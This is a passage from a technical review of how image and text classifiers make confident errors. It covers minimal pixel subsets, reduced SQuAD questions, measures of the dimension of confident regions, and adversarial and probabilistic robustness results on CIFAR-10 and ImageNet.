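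To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the data while keeping the classifier and training method fixed. They could photograph the same classes in new settings, so that pandas no longer appear with bamboo, and train a new network on those images. If the data caused the problem, the new network should need larger and more recognisable subsets of pixels. If it still reaches 99% confidence on a few meaningless pixels, the cause is the classifier or its training. Carter and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,000 images, and accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. But those images come from the same source as CIFAR-10 and probably share many of its shortcuts. On present evidence, the excessive confidence comes from the classifier, although the data contain the shortcuts it uses.

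### The objection that masked images are unfamiliar

A photograph with 95% of its pixels set to one value is unlike anything in the training set, so the network's behaviour on it may be a poor guide to how the network handles ordinary photographs. Kelly and colleagues accept that almost every image their search produces is outside the training distribution, and they treat small subsets partly as a sign that a network handles masking well.

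Networks trained on full images did no better than chance on random 5% subsets, so masking alone does not produce the result. The result also doesn't seem to depend on the mask value, since Carter and colleagues found in 2018 that average values and values sampled from other inputs changed predictions by roughly the same amount. But sampled values also produce an unfamiliar image, and the search can choose among more than 10⁸⁰ ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels. It would help to know how often the same search can find a small subset of a frog photograph that a network confidently classifies as a truck. If it often could, the subsets would have more in common with fooling images than with evidence about frogs.

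The objection does hold against the claim that a network relies on these pixels when it sees the whole photograph, because sufficiency shows only that the pixels are enough by themselves. The location of the pixels can also depend on the algorithm that selects them. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of CIFAR-10 images until the researchers broke ties between pixels at random, which moved the subsets towards the centre. The batched search found subsets near the edges for ResNet18, although the original search had not. Carter and colleagues infer from similar clustering on ImageNet that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds, but they used the batched search there too, so the clustering may be partly an artefact of the search.

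Whichever way the network treats whole photographs, its high confidence on the masked ones is still a fault, as it is on static.

### Questions reduced to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found the same behaviour in text before Carter and colleagues studied images. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, they repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. In SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a span of a given passage, they shortened only the question. They reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the network still gave the same correct answer, while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

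On average, SQuAD questions and questions about images shrank to 2.3 words, and sentences in a test of logical relations shrank to 1.5. The models' confidence fell slightly on the two text tasks and rose on the image task. People's scores on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 when they saw the reduced questions.

Masking 95% of an image also produces a much more unfamiliar input than deleting one word does. For a passage about where two football teams practised, the first word deleted from the question was the team name, "Broncos". The question then had no definite answer, but confidence stayed at about 0.9.

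Feng and colleagues attributed the problem to overconfidence and trained the networks further to spread probability more evenly across possible answers when the input was reduced. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, and the shortest SQuAD questions that still produced the original answer grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0.

Later results complicate this explanation. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) tested BERT and XLNet, two language networks pretrained on large text collections. Across six datasets, questions still shrank to between one and three words on average. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases. The researchers found no evidence that poor calibration explains this, relying partly on earlier findings that such networks are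 better calibrated. But a network can be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still be overconfident on a one-word question, so overconfidence is still a plausible cause.

They have stronger evidence against peculiarities of a single dataset as the explanation, because some of what the networks use when the question is nearly gone seems to be useful on other datasets too. They trained networks on one dataset and tested them on questions that another network had reduced from a different dataset. On average, performance was almost halfway from its level on randomly shortened questions to that on full ones. On SQuAD, 40% of the reduced questions were empty, which suggests that the passage alone often points to a likely answer. Training networks to be less confident on reduced questions lowered their average scores on other datasets by 2.7 points, although the effect varied widely.

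## How large confident regions are and whether size predicts robustness

The searches described so far find individual confident errors, or paths between them, but don't measure how much of the input space a confident region takes up. Size seems relevant to brittleness because a larger region should come close to more images of other classes, but the evidence conflicts. Fort and colleagues found in 2022 that networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to noise and other image corruptions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that networks with higher-dimensional regions are easier to fool with adversarial examples.

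### Why random sampling cannot measure volume

The most natural measure of a region's size is its volume, the share of all valid images that fall inside it. In principle, one could estimate this by running the network on random images and counting how many fall in the region. But a sample of a million images would probably miss both a region that covers one part in 10¹² and one that covers one part in 10¹⁰⁰.

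A region can span most of the range of every input value and still fill a tiny share of the input space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1 after scaling. A cube with sides of 0.9 spans 90% of each number's range but covers only 0.9³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, of the volume. Uniform random sampling would almost certainly miss this cube, even though it contains over 10⁷²⁵⁰ of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 8-bit images of this size.

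### Searching a random slice

Fort and colleagues measure dimension instead. Their method, subspace tomography, searches flat slices of the input space for a given class k:

1. Pick a training photograph X₀ of another class and d random directions at right angles to one another. These define the slice X(θ) = X₀ + θM, where the rows of the matrix M are the directions and θ holds d adjustable numbers.
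2. Starting from θ = 0, use gradient descent to lower −log p_k within the slice.
3. Repeat this ten times with new photographs and directions, for many values of d.
4. Fit a smooth curve to the confidence reached at each d, and read off the value d* at which it crosses 50%.

The effective dimension of the region is then D − d*, where D is the number of input values. If d* is 30 on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension is 3,042.

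The subtraction comes from how flat sets intersect. In three dimensions, a random line almost always meets a plane, but two random lines almost always miss each other. In general, flat sets with dimensions a and b in D-dimensional space meet if a + b is at least D. A region that slices of dimension d* reliably meet therefore behaves, in this respect, like a flat set with at least D − d* dimensions.

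### Gaussian width and the intersection theorem

Confident regions are not flat, so Fort and colleagues extend the argument with the Gaussian width of a set T:

w(T) = E[max over x in T of g·x].

Here g is a random vector with D entries, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The width is the set's average reach in a random direction multiplied by the typical length of g, about √D.

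To apply this to a slice through X₀, they project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around X₀. The projection keeps the direction of each point and discards its distance, which does not change whether a slice through X₀ meets the region. For the projected set S, a theorem by the mathematician Yehoram Gordon, known as "escape through a mesh", gives

Pr(slice misses S) ≥ 1 − 3.5 exp(−(√(D − d) − w(S))²/18)

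whenever w(S) is below √(D − d) (the exact condition differs slightly). Misses are nearly certain when w(S) is far below that value. Hits become possible at around w(S)² = D − d, so Fort and colleagues use w(S)² as the effective dimension. For a flat set with n dimensions, it comes to about n.

The theorem shows when a slice is likely to miss a region, not when it is likely to hit one, so an observed hit rate gives only a lower bound on the region's width. Suppose that half of all 30-dimensional slices on CIFAR-10 meet a region. The exponential must then be at least 1/7, so w(S) is at least √3,042 − 5.9. This makes the effective dimension at least about 2,420, whereas the subtraction gives 3,042. The search can cause an error in the opposite direction, making the dimension look too low, because gradient descent can stall in a slice that does meet the region.

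Projecting onto a sphere makes the measure similar to an angular size. For a ball of radius r whose centre is at distance R from X₀, the effective dimension w(S)² is approximately D(r/R)². If the radius is a tenth of the distance, the effective dimension is about 31, even though the ball extends in all 3,072 directions.

### What the slices found

For a ResNet20 with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension of the confident region was above 3,000 for every class. The estimates were similar for two networks trained from different starting weights. Fort and colleagues contrast these values with the dimension of the photographs, which they estimated from Gaussian width as about 4.5. But that estimate would have been small for any set of 5,000 photographs, the number in each training class, because the squared width of n points on a unit sphere cannot exceed about 2 ln n, which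 is 17 for 5,000 points.

The comparisons between networks are more informative:

| Change | Effective dimension | Performance on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly shuffled training labels | Lower | No better than guessing |
| More training images, from 250 to 50,000 | Higher | Better |
| Added altered copies of the training images | Higher | Better |
| Wider layers | Higher | Better |
| Later stages of training | Higher | Better |
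| Averaging several networks | Lower | Better |

Confident regions were hardest to find at an intermediate stage of training and became easier to find towards the end, so their dimension did not rise steadily. Fort and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

Averaging is the exception to the pattern. For small ensembles, d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. Fort and colleagues explain this by treating the ensemble's region as the intersection of its members' regions. When flat sets intersect, the numbers of dimensions they lack add up, so the intersection of two sets that each lack 30 dimensions lacks 60. At a threshold of 50%, though, a two-member ensemble can reach the required confidence when one member is certain and the other gives the class zero probability. The intersection account should fit better at 99%, where both members must have at least 98% confidence.

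To test robustness, Fort and colleagues trained WideResNets, a family of image networks with adjustable width, at 11 widths, with 15 sets of starting weights for each width. They measured how much accuracy fell when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel, and also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a test set with 15 types of corruption. Networks with a higher effective dimension were more robust on both tests.

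Width could account for much of this. Wider networks had higher-dimensional regions and better accuracy, and they may resist corruption for reasons unrelated to dimension. A stronger test would compare networks of the same width, but Fort and colleagues do not report one. The noise result also covers only two of the ten classes, because the measurements required a lot of computation.

### A linear classifier gets a high dimension too

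A linear classifier can test whether dimension indicates quality, because its regions have a known shape. With two classes, the confident region is a half-space w·x ≥ c. Along a line X₀ + θv, the score is w·X₀ + θ(w·v), which reaches c for some θ unless w·v is zero. Almost every random line therefore meets the region, so d* is 1 and the effective dimension on CIFAR-10 is 3,071, whether or not the trained weights are useful.

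With ten classes, confidence depends on nine differences between logits. If the weights are not degenerate, a nine-dimensional slice contains points where these differences take any chosen values. So d* is at most 9, and the effective dimension is at least 3,063. A linear classifier with random weights also gets this value, although it is useless. A high effective dimension is therefore not evidence of robustness by itself, though it can rank networks within a family, as in the experiments above.

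This calculation allows pixel values of any size. Fort and colleagues state no limit on the pixel values in their slices, so some of the images they found may lie outside the valid range. This is a real possibility for ReLU networks because Hein and colleagues proved that moving far enough in nearly any direction leads to high confidence in some class.

A distance limit changes what the slices measure. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that if a linear classifier's boundary is at distance r from an image, the nearest boundary point within a random m-dimensional slice is about √(D/m) times as far away, where D is the number of input dimensions. With r = 0.5 and D = 3,072, the distance is about 28 along a random line, 5 in a 30-dimensional slice and 0.5 in the full space. Moving a distance of 28 typically changes each pixel by 0.5, enough to turn mid-grey into black or white.

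If the search is limited to a distance L, a slice needs about D(r/L)² dimensions to reach the boundary. For L = 10, that is 8 dimensions when r = 0.5 and 123 when r = 2. The classifier with the closer boundary is easier to attack and has the higher effective dimension. In this simple case, then, a distance limit makes high effective dimension a sign of fragility, which matches the direction of the 2026 result.

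### Collecting samples from noise

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates the dimension of a confident region from points inside it. The researchers start each search from an image of uniform noise. They use gradient steps to raise the classifier's confidence in a class, reset any pixel that leaves the 0 to 1 range, and stop when the confidence reaches a threshold. They repeat this up to a million times to collect a set of images for each class.

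They measure the cloud in two ways. The participation ratio uses the cloud's variances λ₁ to λ_D along its principal directions, which are at right angles to one another:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio equals n, so variances of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give 3. Uneven variances lower the ratio, so variances of 10, 1, 1 and 0 give 1.4.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension from the ratio of each image's distances to its second-closest and closest neighbours in the cloud. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ, so its median is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.007 in a hundred. Reliable estimates in high dimensions require far more samples than anyone can collect, so the researchers treat their estimates for the networks as lower bounds.

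The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, compared with about 10 for photographs of a class. On ImageNet, it was at least 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for photographs.

The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under adversarial attack. The participation ratio fell as this accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate for those networks was about 150, compared with 24 for photographs. The participation ratio also fell as accuracy under attack rose among ImageNet networks.

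The searches also went farther in the more robust networks. The average squared distance from the starting noise to the region was close to zero for the networks with the highest participation ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. A squared distance of 600 corresponds to a typical change of 0.44 per pixel. For the "truck" class, searches that started from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with the distances from noise.

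The researchers conclude that adversarial examples exist because a high-dimensional region fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it.

### Why the studies can both be right

The 2026 paper does not cite the earlier work or discuss the conflict. The studies differ in nearly every respect that matters:

| | Slices (2022) | Searches from noise (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of dimension | How easily random slices meet the region | How evenly the samples vary, and the distances between neighbours |
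| Start of each search | A photograph of another class | Uniform noise |
| Pixel limits | None stated | 0 to 1 |
| Networks compared for robustness | WideResNets of 11 widths | 18 networks, mostly adversarially trained |
| Robustness | Random noise and common corruptions | Small changes chosen to cause an error |
| Higher dimension went with | More robustness | Less robustness |

Differences in the kind of robustness measured could alone explain opposite trends. Suppose that an image lies 0.5 from a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel value moves the image by about 2.8 in total, but its movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The noise would have to move the image ten standard deviations in that direction to cross the boundary. If the weights follow a normal distribution, an attacker can cross it by changing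 each pixel value by about 0.011, or three 8-bit steps, with every change chosen to move the image towards the boundary. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise almost perfectly but fail against a nearly invisible attack.

Noise robustness and adversarial robustness may still be correlated in practice. Fort and colleagues tested random noise partly because earlier work had found that resistance to it helps predict adversarial robustness. If that holds for their networks, the difference between noise tests and adversarial tests cannot fully explain the conflicting results.

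The choice of networks probably matters more. Fort and colleagues do not describe adversarial training of their WideResNets, and networks trained without it usually have close to zero accuracy under attack, as does the ordinary network in the 2026 comparison. The WideResNets would then all be at one end of the 2026 trend. Dimension could rise with noise robustness among them and still fall sharply when adversarially trained networks are included.

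The slice dimensions measured on a well-trained ResNet were within 72 of the maximum for every class, whereas the participation ratios reported in 2026 vary by more than a factor of ten. Nobody appears to have measured slice dimension, participation ratio and both kinds of robustness on the same networks.

### How much of the result comes from the starting noise

The near-maximal dimensions of ordinary networks may largely describe the noise from which the searches began. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for how sample size biases the participation ratio. When every pixel is observed, it becomes

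1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true value).

For uniform noise, the true value is the number of pixel values in an image. With a million samples, the rule gives about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet. These nearly match the figures for the ordinary networks, so a million noise images unmodified by any search would have produced nearly the same result.

This makes sense if the searches barely changed the noise. An ordinary network reaches high confidence after a tiny step, so the final images vary in almost exactly the same ways as the starting ones. The small step shows that confident errors lie close to nearly all noise images, and the participation ratio adds little to that.

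An image has to change more before a robust network's output changes. These larger changes probably share some structure, since they all have to suit the same class, and shared structure makes the variances less even. Participation ratio, distance and adversarial accuracy would then vary together partly because each depends on the size of the change needed.

The result also depends on varied starting images. If every search started from the same grey image and had no random steps, all the samples would be identical, however large the region was.

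Some findings suggest that lower participation ratios accompany recognisable samples and greater robustness. In one network with 71% accuracy under attack, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and those classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, none of the samples were recognisable, and the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog ratio is close to the maximum, but this network still resists many attacks, so a near-maximal ratio in one class doesn't imply that the whole network is defenceless.

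Lower dimension also did not bring the regions' variation close to that of photographs. Even in the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

### Photographs are not the human counterpart of a region

The 2026 paper uses the dimension of photographs to measure human concepts, and describes the gap between networks and people as exponential. But ordinary photographs of cats are only a small part of the set of images that people would confidently call cats, which also includes drawings and photographs with some static over them.

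Static adds variation in every pixel, so the human set extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions. The two-nearest-neighbour method is sensitive to this variation because it measures distances between close neighbours. The participation ratio is less sensitive. If photographs have a ratio of 10, adding independent noise with the same total variance raises it only to about 40. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the same effect in measurements inside transformers, where equal variance in every direction pushes the ratio towards the full number of dimensions.

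The gap between 10 and 3,060 is a poor estimate of how much the human set differs from the networks' regions, because one figure comes from photographs and the other from altered noise. A fairer comparison would sample the human set the way the researchers sampled the networks' regions, for example by having people choose changes to noise until they confidently saw a cat. The human set would probably still be much smaller, since people do not see cats in static.

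The researchers also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description. They found images that CLIP confidently matched to the text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", and these looked like noise, as did the images for "a photo of a bedroom". The first text is meaningless, so a large region for it can't be evidence that CLIP has an overly broad concept.

### From dimension to volume

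The paper's argument depends on volume growing exponentially with dimension. This happens when the set's sides are longer than 1 in the chosen units and stay that length as dimensions are added. If the valid pixel range is scaled to 1, no side can be longer than 1, and the fraction of the input space filled by a cube with sides of 0.9 shrinks by a tenth with each added dimension. At 3,072 dimensions, the cube fills almost none of the space, even though it has the highest possible participation ratio.

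Volume can even increase while the participation ratio falls. For example, static with pixel values spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 has a ratio of 3,072. Brightening or darkening each whole image by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.044 gives one direction about 200 times the variance of each other direction. The ratio then falls to (3,071 + 200)²/(3,071 + 200²) ≈ 248, which is about the value for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. The new set contains all the original static and many brighter and darker versions, and all of it still looks like static.

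At thresholds above 50%, the confident regions of different classes cannot overlap, so their shares of the input space add up to at most 100%. The average share per class is therefore at most 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand. Even if ten regions all have a dimension close to 3,072, at most one can fill more than half of the space.

The link between dimension and distance has a similar gap. The 2026 paper models a region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and random centre, and derives an approximate expected squared distance from a random image:

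(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})².

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, which equals the radius for a ball. On CIFAR-10, the formula gives 512 for a single point and 468 for a ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 dimensions. A high-dimensional region is close to most images only if it also extends far from its center, and the formula gives a distance of zero for a ball only when its radius is at least 22.6.

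A region can also come close to many images without having much volume. Balasubramanian and colleagues found straight arms that run from a photograph of one class towards images of other classes, with much lower confidence between the arms. Such thin structures would be enough to place a confident error close to every photograph, so the distances measured in 2026 are better evidence about adversarial examples than the regions' dimensions are.

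### Whether lower dimension causes robustness

Beyond reporting a correlation, the 2026 researchers argue that networks cannot become robust unless their regions shrink to a dimension close to that of human concepts, and that training could bring this about. But none of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce dimension. Most had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which directly increases the distance an attacker has to cover, and the lower dimension may simply be a consequence.

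The choice of threshold may contribute to the trend. For ImageNet, the researchers required 80% confidence. Robust networks typically have 60% to 70% confidence in photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often have at least 85%. The threshold was therefore higher than a robust network's usual confidence in its correct answers, but often lower than an ordinary network's. Temperature scaling would change which images pass the threshold without changing any prediction, so adversarial accuracy would stay the same. It is unclear how much this would alter the participation ratio.

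On CIFAR-10, the search failed for one class in each of two networks built for robustness. The researchers also excluded networks whose gradients are hard to follow. These gaps probably did not create the trend, but they leave data missing for the cases where confident regions are hardest to reach.

Researchers could test whether lower-dimensional regions make networks more robust by training networks to have them without using adversarial examples, then measuring accuracy under attack. The closest existing evidence comes from Hein and colleagues, who trained networks to be less confident around noise images without altering any photographs. On CIFAR-10, this also lowered average confidence on adversarial examples, so reducing confidence around noise may give some protection elsewhere. But the networks still made many confident errors close to photographs, and the method worked less well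 when Tang and colleagues retested it.

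## How confident regions compare with adversarial example search

The 2026 study of dimension measured robustness by adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. The attacker can add any pattern δ to an image x, as long as no pixel value changes by more than a budget ε and all values stay between 0 and 1. The aim is to find

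max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y),

where y is the correct class, L is the cross-entropy loss −log p_y, and ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, or eight 8-bit steps. They assume that such a small change never alters the reference label, so any new prediction must be an error.

### Projected gradient descent

Finding the exact maximum takes too long for most networks, so attackers approximate it. The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues described in 2017:

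1. Start from a random δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value of x + δ.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Suppose ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, and the random start changes two pixel values by (+3, −5), in units of 1/255. If the loss rises when the first value goes up and the second goes down, the first step moves the changes to (+5, −7). The second step would give (+7, −9), which the projection pulls back to (+7, −8), and the third ends at (+8, −8). Adversarial training runs this search during training and fits the network to the altered images. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* uses ten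 steps for training on CIFAR-10 and 50 for testing.

Any error PGD finds is real, but PGD can get stuck and miss errors that exist. Adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how well a network would do against the best possible attacker. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network whose training focused on the worst of several random changes to each image. The network had 33.5% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD but 0.0% against a 20-step attack with a different objective.

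Benchmarks reduce this problem by combining attacks, usually with AutoAttack. On Zhang and colleagues' public leaderboard, an ordinary ResNet-18 has 94.9% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training with PGD lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 83.8% but raises accuracy under attack to 46.3%. The best of the ten training methods they compare on this network reaches 49.1% under attack. Some networks do much better, including the RobustBench network in the study of dimension, which has 71%.

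### What each search misses

An adversarial example search starts from a correctly classified image and returns at most one nearby image that the network misclassifies. A search for confident regions instead starts from a class and returns inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class, or a description of the set they come from. The two searches can give opposite impressions of how brittle the same network is.

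Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, ran both kinds of search. They let each network reject inputs below a confidence threshold, set so that it still accepted 99% of the unaltered images it classified correctly. When attacked within its training budget of 0.3, an adversarially trained MNIST network had an error rate of only 1.7%. They then ran PGD from random noise instead of digits, with the same budget, to raise the network's confidence in any class. The network accepted all the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, five adversarially trained networks accepted between 72.5% and 78.5% of such images, not much less than the 83.3% an ordinary network accepted.

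High adversarial accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier won't confidently label static as an object. It is also weak evidence against invariance errors, such as still predicting "goose" after the image has been changed into a terrier, because the changed images usually lie far outside the perturbation budget around the original photograph.

Region searches can miss errors close to photographs. Such errors remained common after ACET had removed most of the network's high confidence on inputs near noise. Even a complete description of the images that a network classifies as "truck" would not be enough to tell how easily an attacker could alter a given photograph of a frog to get that label, because that also depends on where the photograph lies in input space.

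Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes where errors are from whether an attack can reach them. For each input x in a chosen reference set, φ(x) is the size of the smallest allowed change that takes x to the decision boundary. Inputs with φ(x) ≤ ε are vulnerable at budget ε. PGD's success rate is a lower bound on the share of vulnerable inputs, because PGD may miss errors near some of them. Huang gives no algorithm for computing φ in a trained network. The choice of reference set also matters, because knowing φ exactly for every photograph would give no information about images of static.

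Adversarial example searches also find two kinds of weakness without distinguishing them. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of each attacked network from different starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after an attack. If the output hardly changed, the attack had found a weakness specific to the attacked network. If it changed as much as it would between real images of the two classes, the attack had probably used features that help predict classes in the data.

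On CIFAR-10, attacks with small budgets often found blind spots in an ordinary network, while those with larger budgets mostly exploited predictive features. Adversarial training protected well against the blind spots, but attacks could still manipulate predictive features once the budget reached about 32/255. Examples that relied on blind spots were also more fragile. With a budget of 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, compared with only 3.9% of examples designed not to fool the copies. Of the latter, 85.7% went back to the correct label. Low adversarial accuracy can therefore come partly from errors that disappear when the image is cropped or rotated slightly.

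### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the amount of space that errors take up around an image with the distance to the nearest one. Suppose the errors fill a half-space whose boundary is at distance d from the image. As in the earlier example of a flat boundary, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value moves the image towards the boundary with a standard deviation of only σ. The share of noisy images that are errors is then μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

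d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.233 away. A typical noise vector has length σ√n in n dimensions, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. A perturbation of length 0.233 spread evenly over all the pixel values would change each by about 0.004, or one 8-bit step. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector would have length 0.17, so the nearest error would be farther away than most noisy points.

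A confident error lies slightly beyond the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives the original image a logit gap of 10, which falls to zero at a distance of 0.233. The gap must fall by another 4.6 before the wrong class gets 99% confidence, which happens at a distance of 0.34. That is still tiny compared with the noise.

Ford and colleagues tested how well the half-space model describes real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

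The formula is only a rough guide for single images. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies (σ = 0.08) of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From this rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at distance 0.246 from the photograph, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

### What the isoperimetric bound covers

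Real errors need not fill a half-space. Ford and colleagues therefore use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about sets of any shape. If errors make up a share μ of the noisy images, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

This is the same expression as before, and an error region that is a half-space reaches the limit exactly. An error region of any other shape with the same error rate is at least as close to the typical noisy image. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy images must be within 0.233 of an error for any network.

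The bound applies to typical noisy images, not to the clean image they surround. Suppose the errors are exactly the points more than 5.71 from the clean image. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all noise vectors with σ = 0.1 have lengths close to 5.54, and about 1% are longer than 5.71. A typical noisy image is then only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error. The claim that errors in noise lead to errors near clean photographs is based on the experiments, and Ford and colleagues describe an exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that resists small changes better than an ordinary one but does no better in noise.

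For noisy images, the five tested networks were already close to the bound, so errors can be moved much farther away only by making fewer errors in noise. Keeping half of the noisy images at least 0.5 from an error at σ = 0.1 would require an error rate no higher than Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. Networks make far more errors than that. One network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

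The connection also provides a low-compute check on claimed defences. Some defences make the gradient uninformative, so PGD fails to find errors that are still there. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences for ImageNet and found that none improved performance under Gaussian noise. However, testing on noise does not replace testing on other corruptions. Adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

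### Why random noise rarely finds the error

The half-space formula also gives the chance that random noise hits a nearby error. If a flat boundary is at distance d and the noise has total length δd, its standard deviation per pixel value is about δd/√n. The chance of crossing is therefore about

Φ(−√n/δ),

which falls roughly as exp(−n/2δ²) as the dimension n grows. On CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change has to land 5.5 standard deviations out, with a chance of about 1.5 in 100 million. Noise 24 times as long has a chance of 1%, which is the case that Ford and colleagues calculate.

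Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured how often noise succeeds. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and attacked each image. They then tried 2,000 random changes on every image that the attack had fooled. The table gives the share of these images on which at least one random change caused an error, in per cent:

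| Longest random change, relative to the attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 5 times | 2.57 | 13.35 | 5.1 |
| 10 times | 40.57 | 57.43 | 36.07 |

These figures are medians over the pairs of classes. Attacks succeeded on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but someone who tested the networks only with noise twice as long as the attack perturbation would have thought them almost perfectly stable. On ImageNet, where images have 49 times as many dimensions as in CIFAR-10, random changes ten times as long as the attack perturbation fooled a ResNet-50 on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

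Random changes still succeeded much more often than a flat boundary would predict. With a chance of 1.5 in 100 million per sample, 2,000 samples should almost never contain an error, but they did for 41% of the CIFAR-10 images. The attack may have missed the nearest error, in which case the random changes were longer relative to the nearest error's distance than the table suggests. Errors may also lie in several directions around the image and so fill more space than one half-space. With a flat boundary, the noise would have to be about 16 times as long as the attack for half of the images to have an error among 2,000 samples. The half-space model estimates the required noise length to within a factor of two but badly underestimates the error rate at shorter lengths.

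Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on very noisy images, which did little to reduce the success of attacks and lowered accuracy considerably. Ford and colleagues saw a moderate gain in robustness from noise training, but Zhang and colleagues found that it left adversarial accuracy at zero. The benefit seems to depend on the noise and the network, and in all of these comparisons it is smaller than the benefit of adversarial training.

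### Probabilistic robustness

Adversarial accuracy depends on whether a single error exists within the budget, however small a part of the neighbourhood it occupies. Probabilistic robustness measures how much of the neighbourhood the network gets right. For an image x with correct class y, it is

PR(x, γ) = Pr(the network assigns x + δ to class y),

where δ is a random change within a radius γ. With uniform noise, each pixel value changes by a random amount between −γ and γ. An image can have a probabilistic robustness of 0.999 and still be vulnerable to every attack.

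Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks on seven datasets to compare methods on both measures. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | PR, γ = 0.03 | PR, γ = 0.08 | PR, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 76.2 | 47.1 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 90.9 | 70.5 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.9 |
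| AT-PR | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 95.5 |

AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that looks for the adversarial example with the largest area of errors around it. It takes about five times as long as ordinary PGD training.

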